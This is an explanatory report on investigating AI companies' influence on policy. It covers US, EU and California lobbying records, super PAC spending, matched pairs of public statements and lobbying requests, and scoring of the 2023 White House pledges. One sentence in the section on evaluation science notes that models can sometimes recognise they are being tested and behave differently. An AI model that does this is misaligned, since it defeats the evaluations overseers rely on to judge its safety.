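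## Read lobbying disclosures and political spending

In the United States, an investigator can start with the quarterly lobbying reports that federal law requires. These show which bills and subjects a company lobbied on and roughly how much it spent, but not what it asked for.

### What a US lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who contacts certain officials more than once for a paying client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and an outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500.

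Registrants have 20 days after each quarter to file a lobbying report, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, *Reports by registered lobbyists*. Each report names the client, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It also gives the amount spent or earned, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Registrants choose general issue codes, such as DEF for defence, and list specific issues under each one, with bill numbers where possible. Since the summer of 2026, one public website has combined the House and Senate search pages, according to State and Federal Communications' *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (2026).

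The law leaves out a lot of contact with officials. A chief executive who often meets senators, but spends less than 20% of their time on lobbying, does not count as a lobbyist. The law also does not cover contact with most career civil servants, including some very senior ones, so a company's engineers could spend weeks advising government scientists on how to test AI models without making a reportable contact.

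The biggest gap in lobbying disclosures is that companies don't have to say which side they took. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on AI provisions in a large budget bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). One proposed provision would have effectively barred states from regulating AI. OpenAI and Google pushed for it and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Companies on opposite sides could have described their lobbying in the same words, so readers have to find each company's position in other sources, such as letters and consultation responses.

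Press releases are a poor substitute for lobbying and spending records. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies and found that they were only weakly related to lobbying and campaign contributions. The stances were on divisive issues such as climate change and abortion, which are mostly remote from a company's main business. The link may be stronger when AI companies talk about AI, but an investigator shouldn't assume that it is.

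### How to search the filings

A search of lobbying disclosures starts with a list of the names a company's lobbying may be filed under. OpenAI files its *Lobbying Report* as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". Its nonprofit arm separately reported $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when the company reported $620,000, so a search for the company alone would have missed about a fifth of the total. The list should also include outside firms. The Washington Examiner names four that have worked for Anthropic. Congress.wiki, which republishes lobbying data, lists one firm's client as "Anthropic, PBC" rather than "Anthropic".

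The investigator then downloads every quarterly report and keeps only the latest version of each. Legilist, another copy of the official data, lists an original Anthropic report for $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and an amended one for $920,000. Counting both would raise the company's total for the year from $3.13 million to $4.04 million.

The next step is to tag each entry by bill and risk area, using the same categories as for the pledges. Two people should do this separately, and they should read the bills, since a bill's contents may not be clear from its title.

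The most common mistake in totaling lobbying spending is double counting. Dan Auble, a researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, explains in *Income vs Expenses* that a company's own report already includes what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reports counts the same dollars twice. The Washington Examiner put Anthropic's spending for the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million, while the company reported $840,000. The newspaper probably added the outside firms' reports to the company's own.

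Finally, the investigator plots the tagged entries against the dates of pledges. Plotting total spending is less useful. Anthropic's spending rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in the quarter of the 2024 Seoul summit, but it also rose in each of the next five quarters. Conway and colleagues found that companies tend to lobby more when policymaking is most active, which is also when governments are likely to ask for pledges. The reports don't give dates for individual contacts, so the investigator can't tell from them whether a company lobbied before or after a mid-quarter pledge.

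### Anthropic from April to June 2026

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, for example, lists 76 entries under seven issue codes. Many entries appear under several codes, so only 25 are distinct. The table sorts those 25 by subject, though another coder might classify a few differently.

| Subject | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, export controls and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | 6 | Chip Security Act |
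| Defence, intelligence and government purchasing | 5 | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security | 3 | Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act |
| Children and consumer safety | 2 | KIDS Act |
| General AI rules and oversight | 2 | "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" |
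| Energy, health care and the federal budget | 3 | "Energy Infrastructure" |

The share of this that concerns catastrophic risks is 12% if only the row on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national security counts, and 44% if general AI rules and export controls count too. Export controls are especially hard to classify, because they can both keep powerful AI away from hostile governments and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

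About 16% of the entries concern jobs, although none of the 12 company frameworks discussed earlier lists job losses as a risk. This counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to distract officials from present harms. But the company could have lobbied against the bills on jobs, and one entry might represent a single email or dozens of meetings.

Auble says that nobody can accurately calculate spending on a single issue from these reports. Congress.wiki ranks issues by splitting each filing's amount evenly among them, but the result depends on how the issues are grouped. Anthropic spent $1.97 million that quarter, according to Quartz (2026). If we split that evenly among the 25 entries, health care gets about $79,000. If we split it among the seven codes first, health care gets about $281,000, because it is the only entry under its code.

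Comparing the report with the previous quarter's is more informative. Anthropic (2026) named three bills by number in its first-quarter report and twelve in its second. Congress numbers bills in order, and six of the nine added bills have higher numbers than any the company had named from the same chamber, so they were probably newer. The other three, including the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, already existed, so Anthropic either became more interested in them or started listing its work in more detail.

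One quarter's report isn't enough. In the earlier report, Anthropic listed three new lobbyists and their previous government jobs, including a White House liaison to the Senate and a congressional deputy chief of staff. In the second-quarter report, the space for previous jobs is blank for all seven lobbyists, so someone who read only that report might conclude that none of them had worked in government.

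### Records in Brussels and California

An investigator can do a similar search in the European Union. Organisations in the EU's Transparency Register give a yearly range for their lobbying costs, and list the proposals they try to influence, the associations they belong to and the consultancies they pay. The ranges can hide fairly large changes in spending. The register is more useful alongside the European Commission's published lists of meetings that commissioners, their advisers and senior officials hold with lobbyists. These lists give the date and subject of each meeting, so an investigator can see whether it came before or after a pledge, but they often describe the subject in only a few words. Companies don't have to state their position in either record.

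In California, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with the state, listing the bills and agencies they tried to influence and what they paid. Legislative committees also publish bill analyses, which often name the organisations for and against each bill. An investigator can often match the two to work out which side a company took, something federal reports don't allow.

State records also reveal activity that federal lobbying reports miss. In January 2026, OpenAI filed a statement in California naming a committee it sponsors, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). The name alone doesn't show whether the committee was set up to protect children or to serve its sponsor's interests, as the tobacco industry's youth programmes did. To judge that, an investigator would need to compare the measures the committee supports with the other child safety bills pending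 at the time.

### What the totals can and cannot show

AI companies' spending has grown quickly, though Meta still spends far more than the specialist AI developers. The table gives recent quarterly totals for federal lobbying. The older figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The newer ones come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Quartz, 2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

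| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Amazon | July–September 2025 | $4.4 million |
| Google | July–September 2025 | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | July–September 2025 | $2.0 million |

The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The group may have counted outside firms twice.

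High spending is not evidence of steering. Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and content moderation. Even a company that lobbied only on AI might be asking for stricter rules, or negotiating the terms of a bill that officials were already considering. A sudden rise in spending can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is about as likely when a company is responding to Congress as when it is trying to set Congress's agenda.

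Not all AI lobbying is about safety. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but that category is broad. One firm with large AI revenue reported working for Nvidia on international trade in semiconductors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 AI lobbyists in 2025, and this count includes people who lobbied on data centres or self-driving vehicles, according to the group's *Generative Influence*.

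The label "AI safety" can mislead even when it describes a single company's lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying focused partly on "AI safety standards". The closest entry in the company's filing is "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The filing uses the word "safety" only for a package of bills on children's online safety.

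Like filings to investors, lobbying records can show that a company knew about a subject missing from its pledges. OpenAI lobbied on copyright in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government. To draw conclusions about the 2023 White House commitments, which left out copyright, an investigator would need similar records from before the talks that produced them.

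### Trade associations, research and former officials

Trade associations let companies lobby for things they might not want to ask for under their own names. An association must identify a member in its filings only if the member pays more than $5,000 toward its lobbying in a quarter and actively helps direct the work. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House say that paying dues alone doesn't count as active participation. A company could therefore publicly support a bill while its dues help pay for a campaign against it.

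An investigator should collect membership lists from company and association websites, note who has a board seat, and search for the associations' own filings. Eleven big technology companies and their leading associations together spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026).

Companies can also influence officials by funding research groups, whose papers do not appear in lobbying reports. Checking who paid for the studies that officials receive is one way to trace this influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations and other requests for comment on AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil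 society supplied more research and legal sources. It found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone. This makes it less likely that companies dominate by filling the public record with studies, but they may also share research in private briefings.

Groups without AI products to sell use some of the same channels. Coefficient Giving, a funder concerned about the safety of advanced AI, has lobbyists, according to Legis1. If a Senate office hears about catastrophic risks from both the funder and a company, an investigator can't attribute any change in the office's priorities to the company alone.

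Lobbyists' job histories show some moves between government and industry, but a former official who joins a company as a policy researcher might never appear in a filing. Moves from a company into government matter at least as much for steering, because the person may then help choose which risks an agency studies. Investigators can look for these moves in agency staff announcements and officials' financial disclosures.

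### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending may reveal a company's side more clearly than lobbying reports do, because candidates have voting records and public positions. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give directly to candidates. By April 2026, major AI players had put almost $200 million into them, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026).

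Leading the Future, one of the largest AI-focused political committees, has backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In November 2025, it announced a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to its own committees, including one focused on California, according to Issue One (2025).

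Some of the money supports stricter rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Each Anthropic employee can also contribute up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

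In early 2026, the committees against strict rules had far more money than their opponents. The head of one advocacy group told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an exaggeration given Anthropic's donation.

These donations don't fit the accusation that AI companies exaggerate catastrophic risks to distract from present harms. Leading the Future campaigned against a legislator who wanted rules on severe risks, which better fits the accusation that companies put innovation ahead of every risk. Anthropic's gift is consistent with both sincere concern and a wish for rules that burden rivals. Investigators should also separate a company's donations from its executives'. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are better evidence of his preferences than of OpenAI's.

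### InfluenceMap's scores for climate lobbying

Researchers who study climate lobbying have already faced incomplete records and companies that lobby through associations. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, coded each lobbying record by whether the lobbyist worked only on climate policy or on several issues. This improved its estimate of lobbying spending but did not show anyone's position.

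InfluenceMap, a think tank based in London, scores positions instead. It divides climate policy into specific questions, such as whether a company supports carbon pricing or renewable energy targets. Its analysts look for evidence in sources such as company websites, consultation responses, executives' statements and financial reports. They compare each piece of evidence with a benchmark based on climate science and on policies that governments have proposed to meet the Paris Agreement, then score it from −2 for strong opposition to +2 for strong support.

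InfluenceMap combines these scores into a figure from 0 to 100 for the company's own lobbying. It calculates a second figure from the scores of the company's trade associations, giving more weight to closer relationships, and uses both to assign a grade from A+ to F. It also measures how actively the company lobbies, to distinguish companies that rarely speak about climate policy from those that campaign constantly.

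An AI version would need its own benchmark, because AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement. The scores could record whether companies support or oppose specific provisions, such as independent audits of powerful models, rules on discrimination in hiring, or disclosure of training data. Researchers could choose provisions that independent experts had recommended before the companies began lobbying on them. People would still disagree about which provisions are good, so the scores should not treat every strict rule as an improvement.

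A single grade would also hide the inconsistencies an investigator is looking for. Suppose a hypothetical company scores 80 for its support of rules on catastrophic risks and 20 for its support of rules on present harms, while its main trade association scores 20 on both. An average would make the company look moderate. Separate scores would show that it supports only the rules on catastrophic risks and helps fund an association that opposes both kinds.

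## Compare what companies say in public with what they ask of lawmakers

An investigator can read a company's letters, consultation responses and proposed amendments to find out whether it supported or opposed a bill, then compare these with its public statements. If a company publicly calls for regulation and then asks officials to weaken a bill, it may be misleading people, or it may want regulation but dislike that bill.

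### How to build matched pairs

A matched pair is a public statement and a request to government that the same company made about the same risk within a set period. Twelve months is a reasonable period, since AI products and opinions about them change quickly. Public statements include pledges, speeches and testimony. Requests include any case where the company asks officials for a particular decision.

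A large company makes hundreds of public statements, so anyone looking for a contradiction will find one. To avoid this, the investigator should choose the companies, risks and period first, then collect every request that fits and pair each one with the public statement closest to it in date. Each pair gets one of four codes:

- **Consistent:** the company asks officials for roughly what it supports in public.
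- **Weaker in private:** it supports the same goal but asks for a narrower, later or less binding duty. This code applies even if the company publishes its letter.
- **Opposed:** it asks officials to reject a measure that would require what it supports in public.
- **Silent:** it raises the risk in public but not with officials who are deciding what to do about it.

A request should count only if officials could still act on it when the company made it, because a company gives up very little by praising a law after a governor has signed it.

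Some consultations are of little use for this comparison. A group of experts that advised California on AI received more than 60 submissions on its draft report, at least a quarter of them from industry. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises this feedback without naming who said what. An investigator could use only the responses that companies chose to publish, which are probably the least embarrassing.

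Two people should code the pairs separately, as with the pledges, and then compare the results across risks. If a company's requests to lawmakers match its public statements on catastrophic risks but are weaker or contradict them on present harms, that supports the accusation that it uses catastrophic risks to hide present harms. If its requests are weaker on both, it probably just wants less regulation.

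### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that the company had asked the European Union for lighter rules. Its evidence was documents that TIME magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

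The central document is a white paper on the draft AI Act that OpenAI sent in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. The paper's registration stamp is from May 2023. The draft Act put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. OpenAI worried that the proposed wording would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself.

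One proposed clause exempted a provider that forbade high-risk uses, unless it had good reason to think people might misuse its system. OpenAI rightly objected that this could reward companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested exempting providers that forbade high-risk uses, periodically checked for possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This would have fixed the incentive, but also kept OpenAI's main products out of the strictest category.

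OpenAI made two other requests of this kind. A proposal in the European Parliament would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced convincing fake recordings of real people or text that people could mistake for human writing. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's separate rules about disclosing AI-generated content. The draft also required a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the law's requirements, after every substantial modification. OpenAI wanted an exemption for changes that made a system safer. If such a change turned out to cause harm, the company would have to reverse it and get a new assessment before trying again.

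The draft that EU legislators approved in 2023 created a separate category with fewer requirements for "foundation models" instead of treating general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had encouraged this approach, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Digital Watch concludes that the lobbying succeeded, but it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed because Microsoft and Google had already made similar arguments.

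OpenAI said in its defence that EU policymakers had asked for its comments, according to a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*. That makes it less likely that OpenAI raised the subject itself, although the policymakers presumably did not tell it what to say.

I would code this pair as weaker in private, but it is a poor match. Altman was talking about the most powerful systems, while the white paper dealt mainly with GPT-3 and came eight months earlier. A company could sincerely want strict licensing for future models and lighter rules for the ones it already sells. It could also have changed its mind after ChatGPT. Still, the difference in subject is what critics would expect if the public statements were a distraction. Altman publicly asked for control of very powerful AI after his company had sought looser rules in Brussels on systems that people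 might use for hiring or deepfakes. A request from the spring of 2023 would be much better evidence.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better test. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks for severe risks, so the legislature was considering a binding version of what they had just promised.

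OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models instead. The pledge and the letter were only three months apart, so this pair counts as opposed.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is highly critical of the industry, instead contrasts OpenAI's opposition to the state bill with Altman's statement to the Senate that regulation was "essential". The two were 15 months apart, which is outside a twelve-month window. Altman had also asked for a federal agency, so opposing a state bill was not a clear reversal. If the preference for federal law was sincere, though, OpenAI should later have supported a federal law about as strict as the state bill.

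Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed during the debate. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalise companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and opposed creating a new state agency. These proposals were weaker than its public support for safeguards would suggest. Wiener accepted some of the changes. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain of this.

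The AI Now Institute calls this waffling, which seems unfair, since the bill had changed too. Anthropic might have become more favourable because legislators had met objections it raised in good faith, or because it had simply obtained a weaker law. We can't tell which from the letters alone. Either way, Anthropic was bargaining over a bill legislators had already written, which is ordinary lobbying rather than agenda-steering.

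The bill dealt with catastrophic risks, so OpenAI's opposition does not fit well with the theory that the company promotes rules on catastrophe to keep officials from addressing present harms. It fits better with the theory that companies prefer voluntary standards to any law. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### State laws and federal preemption since 2025

Companies made their next major requests in early 2025, when the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates research on information technology, published 10,068 responses, so an investigator can read what each company asked for.

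*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examines 45 of the responses closely. It finds broad industry support for American leadership and light regulation, but disagreement about much else. OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. Meta complained about the complexity of state rules. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits. Anthropic was the notable exception, saying that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them.

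Anthropic's request is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because the new administration had made clear that it wanted fewer barriers to AI. The other companies' lack of interest in safety is harder to interpret, because they may only have been answering the question that officials asked. That autumn, the White House went further and asked which existing rules it should cut, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). Responses to that question show which rules companies dislike, but not whether they would have complained without being asked.

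Carvão and colleagues also used a language model to sort all the responses by "worldview", but this part of the study is less useful. The model could give each response only two of six labels, such as "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". The researchers told it to choose the national security label whenever a response stressed American leadership in international competition. A company that wrote about both competition with China and dangerous models might therefore not count as a safety advocate. The researchers also put trade associations and large companies outside technology under "civil society", so that group represents the public poorly.

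Whether a request for preemption is inconsistent with a pledge depends on the federal rule that would replace the state ones. A company could reasonably want one strict national law instead of 50 different ones. But in its response to the White House, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, which is evidence against the idea that it opposed SB 1047 mainly because it thought the rules should be federal. The 2025 budget bill provision that OpenAI and Google supported and Anthropic opposed was even more one-sided. It would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating a comparable federal law. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

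California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. The endorsement matched the company's public promises, although it also suited a company that already published a framework. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had signed the EU code, so the request was consistent with its pledges but would probably have spared it any additional work.

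New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, is a similar law on severe risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of it after she signed it, so those statements don't count as requests to lawmakers.

The table codes some of these cases. I chose them because the records are good, so they don't show how often companies are consistent.

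| Company | Public statement | Request | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023: a US agency should license the most powerful systems | September 2022: the EU should not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | Weaker in private, but a poor match |
| OpenAI | May 2024: promises to publish a framework for severe risks | August 2024: California should reject SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Anthropic | May 2024: makes the same promise | July 2024: SB 1047 should not enforce standards before harm occurs | Weaker in private |
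| Anthropic | May 2024: makes the same promise | August 2024: the amended SB 1047 is probably worth its costs | Consistent |
| Anthropic | May 2025: publishes an updated framework | September 2025: California should pass SB 53 | Consistent |
| Meta | July 2024: openly released models are good for innovation | March 2025: the US should not restrict exports of open models | Consistent |

Meta's pair of public and lobbying positions shows that consistency is not the same as concern for safety, since a company that openly opposes a rule and lobbies against it gets a perfect score.

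Only the first pair involves present harms to any great extent, so the table cannot show whether companies treat present harms differently from catastrophic risks. That would require pairs on subjects such as discrimination, privacy and fraud. The table also has no example of a company raising an issue in public but not with officials, partly because silence takes more work to establish. The investigator has to read everything the company sent to the officials involved.

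### What businesses put in public comments

The November 2026 study of public comments on AI by Tran and colleagues provides some evidence against another suspicion, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that officials and campaigners lack the time or expertise to check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls overwhelming regulators in this way "information capture".

The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 US dockets, which are the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They removed very short comments, duplicates and some other documents, leaving 2,664. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The difference was largest for research articles, which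 universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work either. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities.

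Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and more than twice as many government sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case. An investigator who read only the companies' own comments would therefore miss some of what the industry asked for.

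These results don't rule out information capture. Comparing comments of equal length shows who cites more per page, but flooding depends on the total number of pages. Businesses submitted more of the 2,664 comments than any other group. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical material. This probably made little difference, because only 165 submissions had several attachments. A comment can also be full of technical claims without citing anything. Finally, the study is weak evidence about AI developers because its business category covers companies of all kinds.

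The researchers point out that companies often ask for "evidence-based" policy but supply less evidence than most other organisations. They call this a possible delaying tactic. It could also mean that companies rely on their own experience, which they can describe without citing sources.

### What senators heard in six hearings

Testimony to Congress is both a public statement and a way to influence lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It groups the testimony into themes and identifies three ideas that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must stay ahead to protect American values.

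In the clearest example, Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that uncertainty. Blumenthal could have got the idea from someone other than Altman.

In other examples, the senators spoke before the witnesses, so the examples don't show that senators learned from them. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and William Dally of Nvidia used the same metaphor at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that promotes Chinese Communist values at the first hearing, but the executive whom Leach quotes warning against China's approach to regulation spoke at the fifth. Companies may have spread these ideas before the hearings began, but the transcripts cannot show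 that.

Leach says that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings came from technology companies. Leach also counts the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, though Bengio had signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development.

One person did the coding, and Leach set out to find ideas that favoured industry, so another reader might have found different themes. Senators also heard a lot about danger at these hearings. Altman said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and he called for licensing. If Leach's three themes did influence the senators, they probably made the senators reluctant to slow AI down for any reason. That fits the accusation that companies talk about innovation and national rivalry to draw attention away from all risks, rather than the accusation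 that they talk about catastrophe to distract from present harms.

### Is the science too young for law?

Companies often give lawmakers a more technical reason to wait, which is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI's dangers well enough. Yew and Judge argue that this claim helps companies steer regulators toward voluntary standards.

Their argument concerns evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In their safety frameworks, companies promise to add safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has become dangerous. This works only if the tests are reliable, and in its 2025 framework Anthropic describes them as providing "strong evidence" of a model's skill. But when companies write to governments, they stress how immature the tests are. In a 2023 response to the US government, OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" and urged officials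 to help develop it. Research on evaluations then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, while its unfinished state remains a reason not to pass a law. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help pay for some of this research through the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers.

Yew and Judge make a similar argument about alignment methods, which are techniques for making a model behave as its developer intends. Some of these use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Yew and Judge worry that promoting such methods as automatic draws attention away from the people who label data and test models, and makes it harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. They note that a European Parliament document described one of Anthropic's methods as ensuring that AI follows its rules. This is weaker evidence than their material on evaluations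 because it shows only that officials accepted an overly confident description, not that Anthropic used it to ask them to relax a law.

Casper and colleagues likened calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They also argue that governments that insist on strong evidence before acting will tend to neglect risks that are new or that companies have little reason to study. They accept that evidence is essential, and argue that governments should begin with rules that help produce it, such as requirements to document and report risks.

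The companies' case for caution is still strong. A law can take years to change, so if legislators require a test that turns out to be bad, companies may have to keep using it long after its flaws are known. A poor test can also make a dangerous model look safe, and passing it might help the developer defend itself in court. These problems do arise with AI, since models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers with no products to sell have also warned against relying on benchmarks. A company is not being hypocritical if it uses a test that it would not want in a law, since it can replace its own test within weeks if a better one appears.

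Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows how easily people can misread an argument against a detailed law as an argument against any law. Yew and Judge present his remark about legislating "too prescriptively, too early" as part of a push against regulation. But they also quote him on the benefits of pushing AI companies to develop the science, and he told Newsom that the bill was probably worth its costs.

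That distinction suggests a way to test whether a company's caution is sincere. Legislators can require companies to publish their test results, report serious incidents or let outsiders examine their models without deciding which tests are best. A company that worries only about locking in bad tests should support rules like these, as Anthropic did with SB 53. It should also be able to say what evidence would justify a stricter law. A company that opposes even the rules that would produce this evidence is probably using the immature science as an excuse.

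## Compare the pledges with what companies did later

Warning a government about a danger costs a company very little. If the company urges regulators to worry about biological weapons but spends almost nothing on stopping its own models from helping to build them, the warning is weak evidence of sincere concern. An expensive precaution that no law required is stronger evidence, because a company that only wanted to influence regulators would have had less reason to take it.

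A company's conduct can still mislead. Paying outsiders to find flaws in its chatbot makes the chatbot safer, but also makes it a better product. An investigator should therefore ask what the company would have done if it cared only about profit, and give it credit only for doing more than that. Low spending is ambiguous too, since a company may care about a risk without having found anything useful to spend money on.

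### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, scoring 16 companies on their 30 yes-or-no indicators. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers read safety frameworks, technical reports, bug bounty rules and other company publications, and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect anything companies have done since.

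The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. No company showed that it had kept every promise.

The average slightly overstates how well the companies did. Eight of them got full marks on watermarking although they did not make models that produce audio or images. Palantir got another three points for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Without these 35 points, the average falls to about 50%.

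The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most capable models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A company could earn two of the 30 points just by being a member, because members share information about risks through the forum, but that explains only about 7 of the 34 percentage points separating the two groups.

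Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed that September, averaging 69% compared with 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices matched the commitments more closely. If so, some of the promises may have described what the leading companies already did, which would suit a company that hoped to turn its own practices into a standard. But the first group included most of the leading developers, which may simply have taken safety more seriously or published more about it.

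Scoring documents from before July 2023 on the same indicators would help to separate these explanations, and would also show whether the pledge changed anything. For example, all 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, but they would presumably have reported that anyway to sell the models.

### One promise, scored from start to finish

The companies that signed in 2023 promised to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect their unreleased model weights. Such a programme might catch an employee who tries to copy the weights for a competitor or a foreign government.

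Wang and colleagues turned this promise into a question: has the company implemented insider threat detection for its models or AI services? Two researchers answered it separately for each company, giving a source and a quotation for each score. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on an answer.

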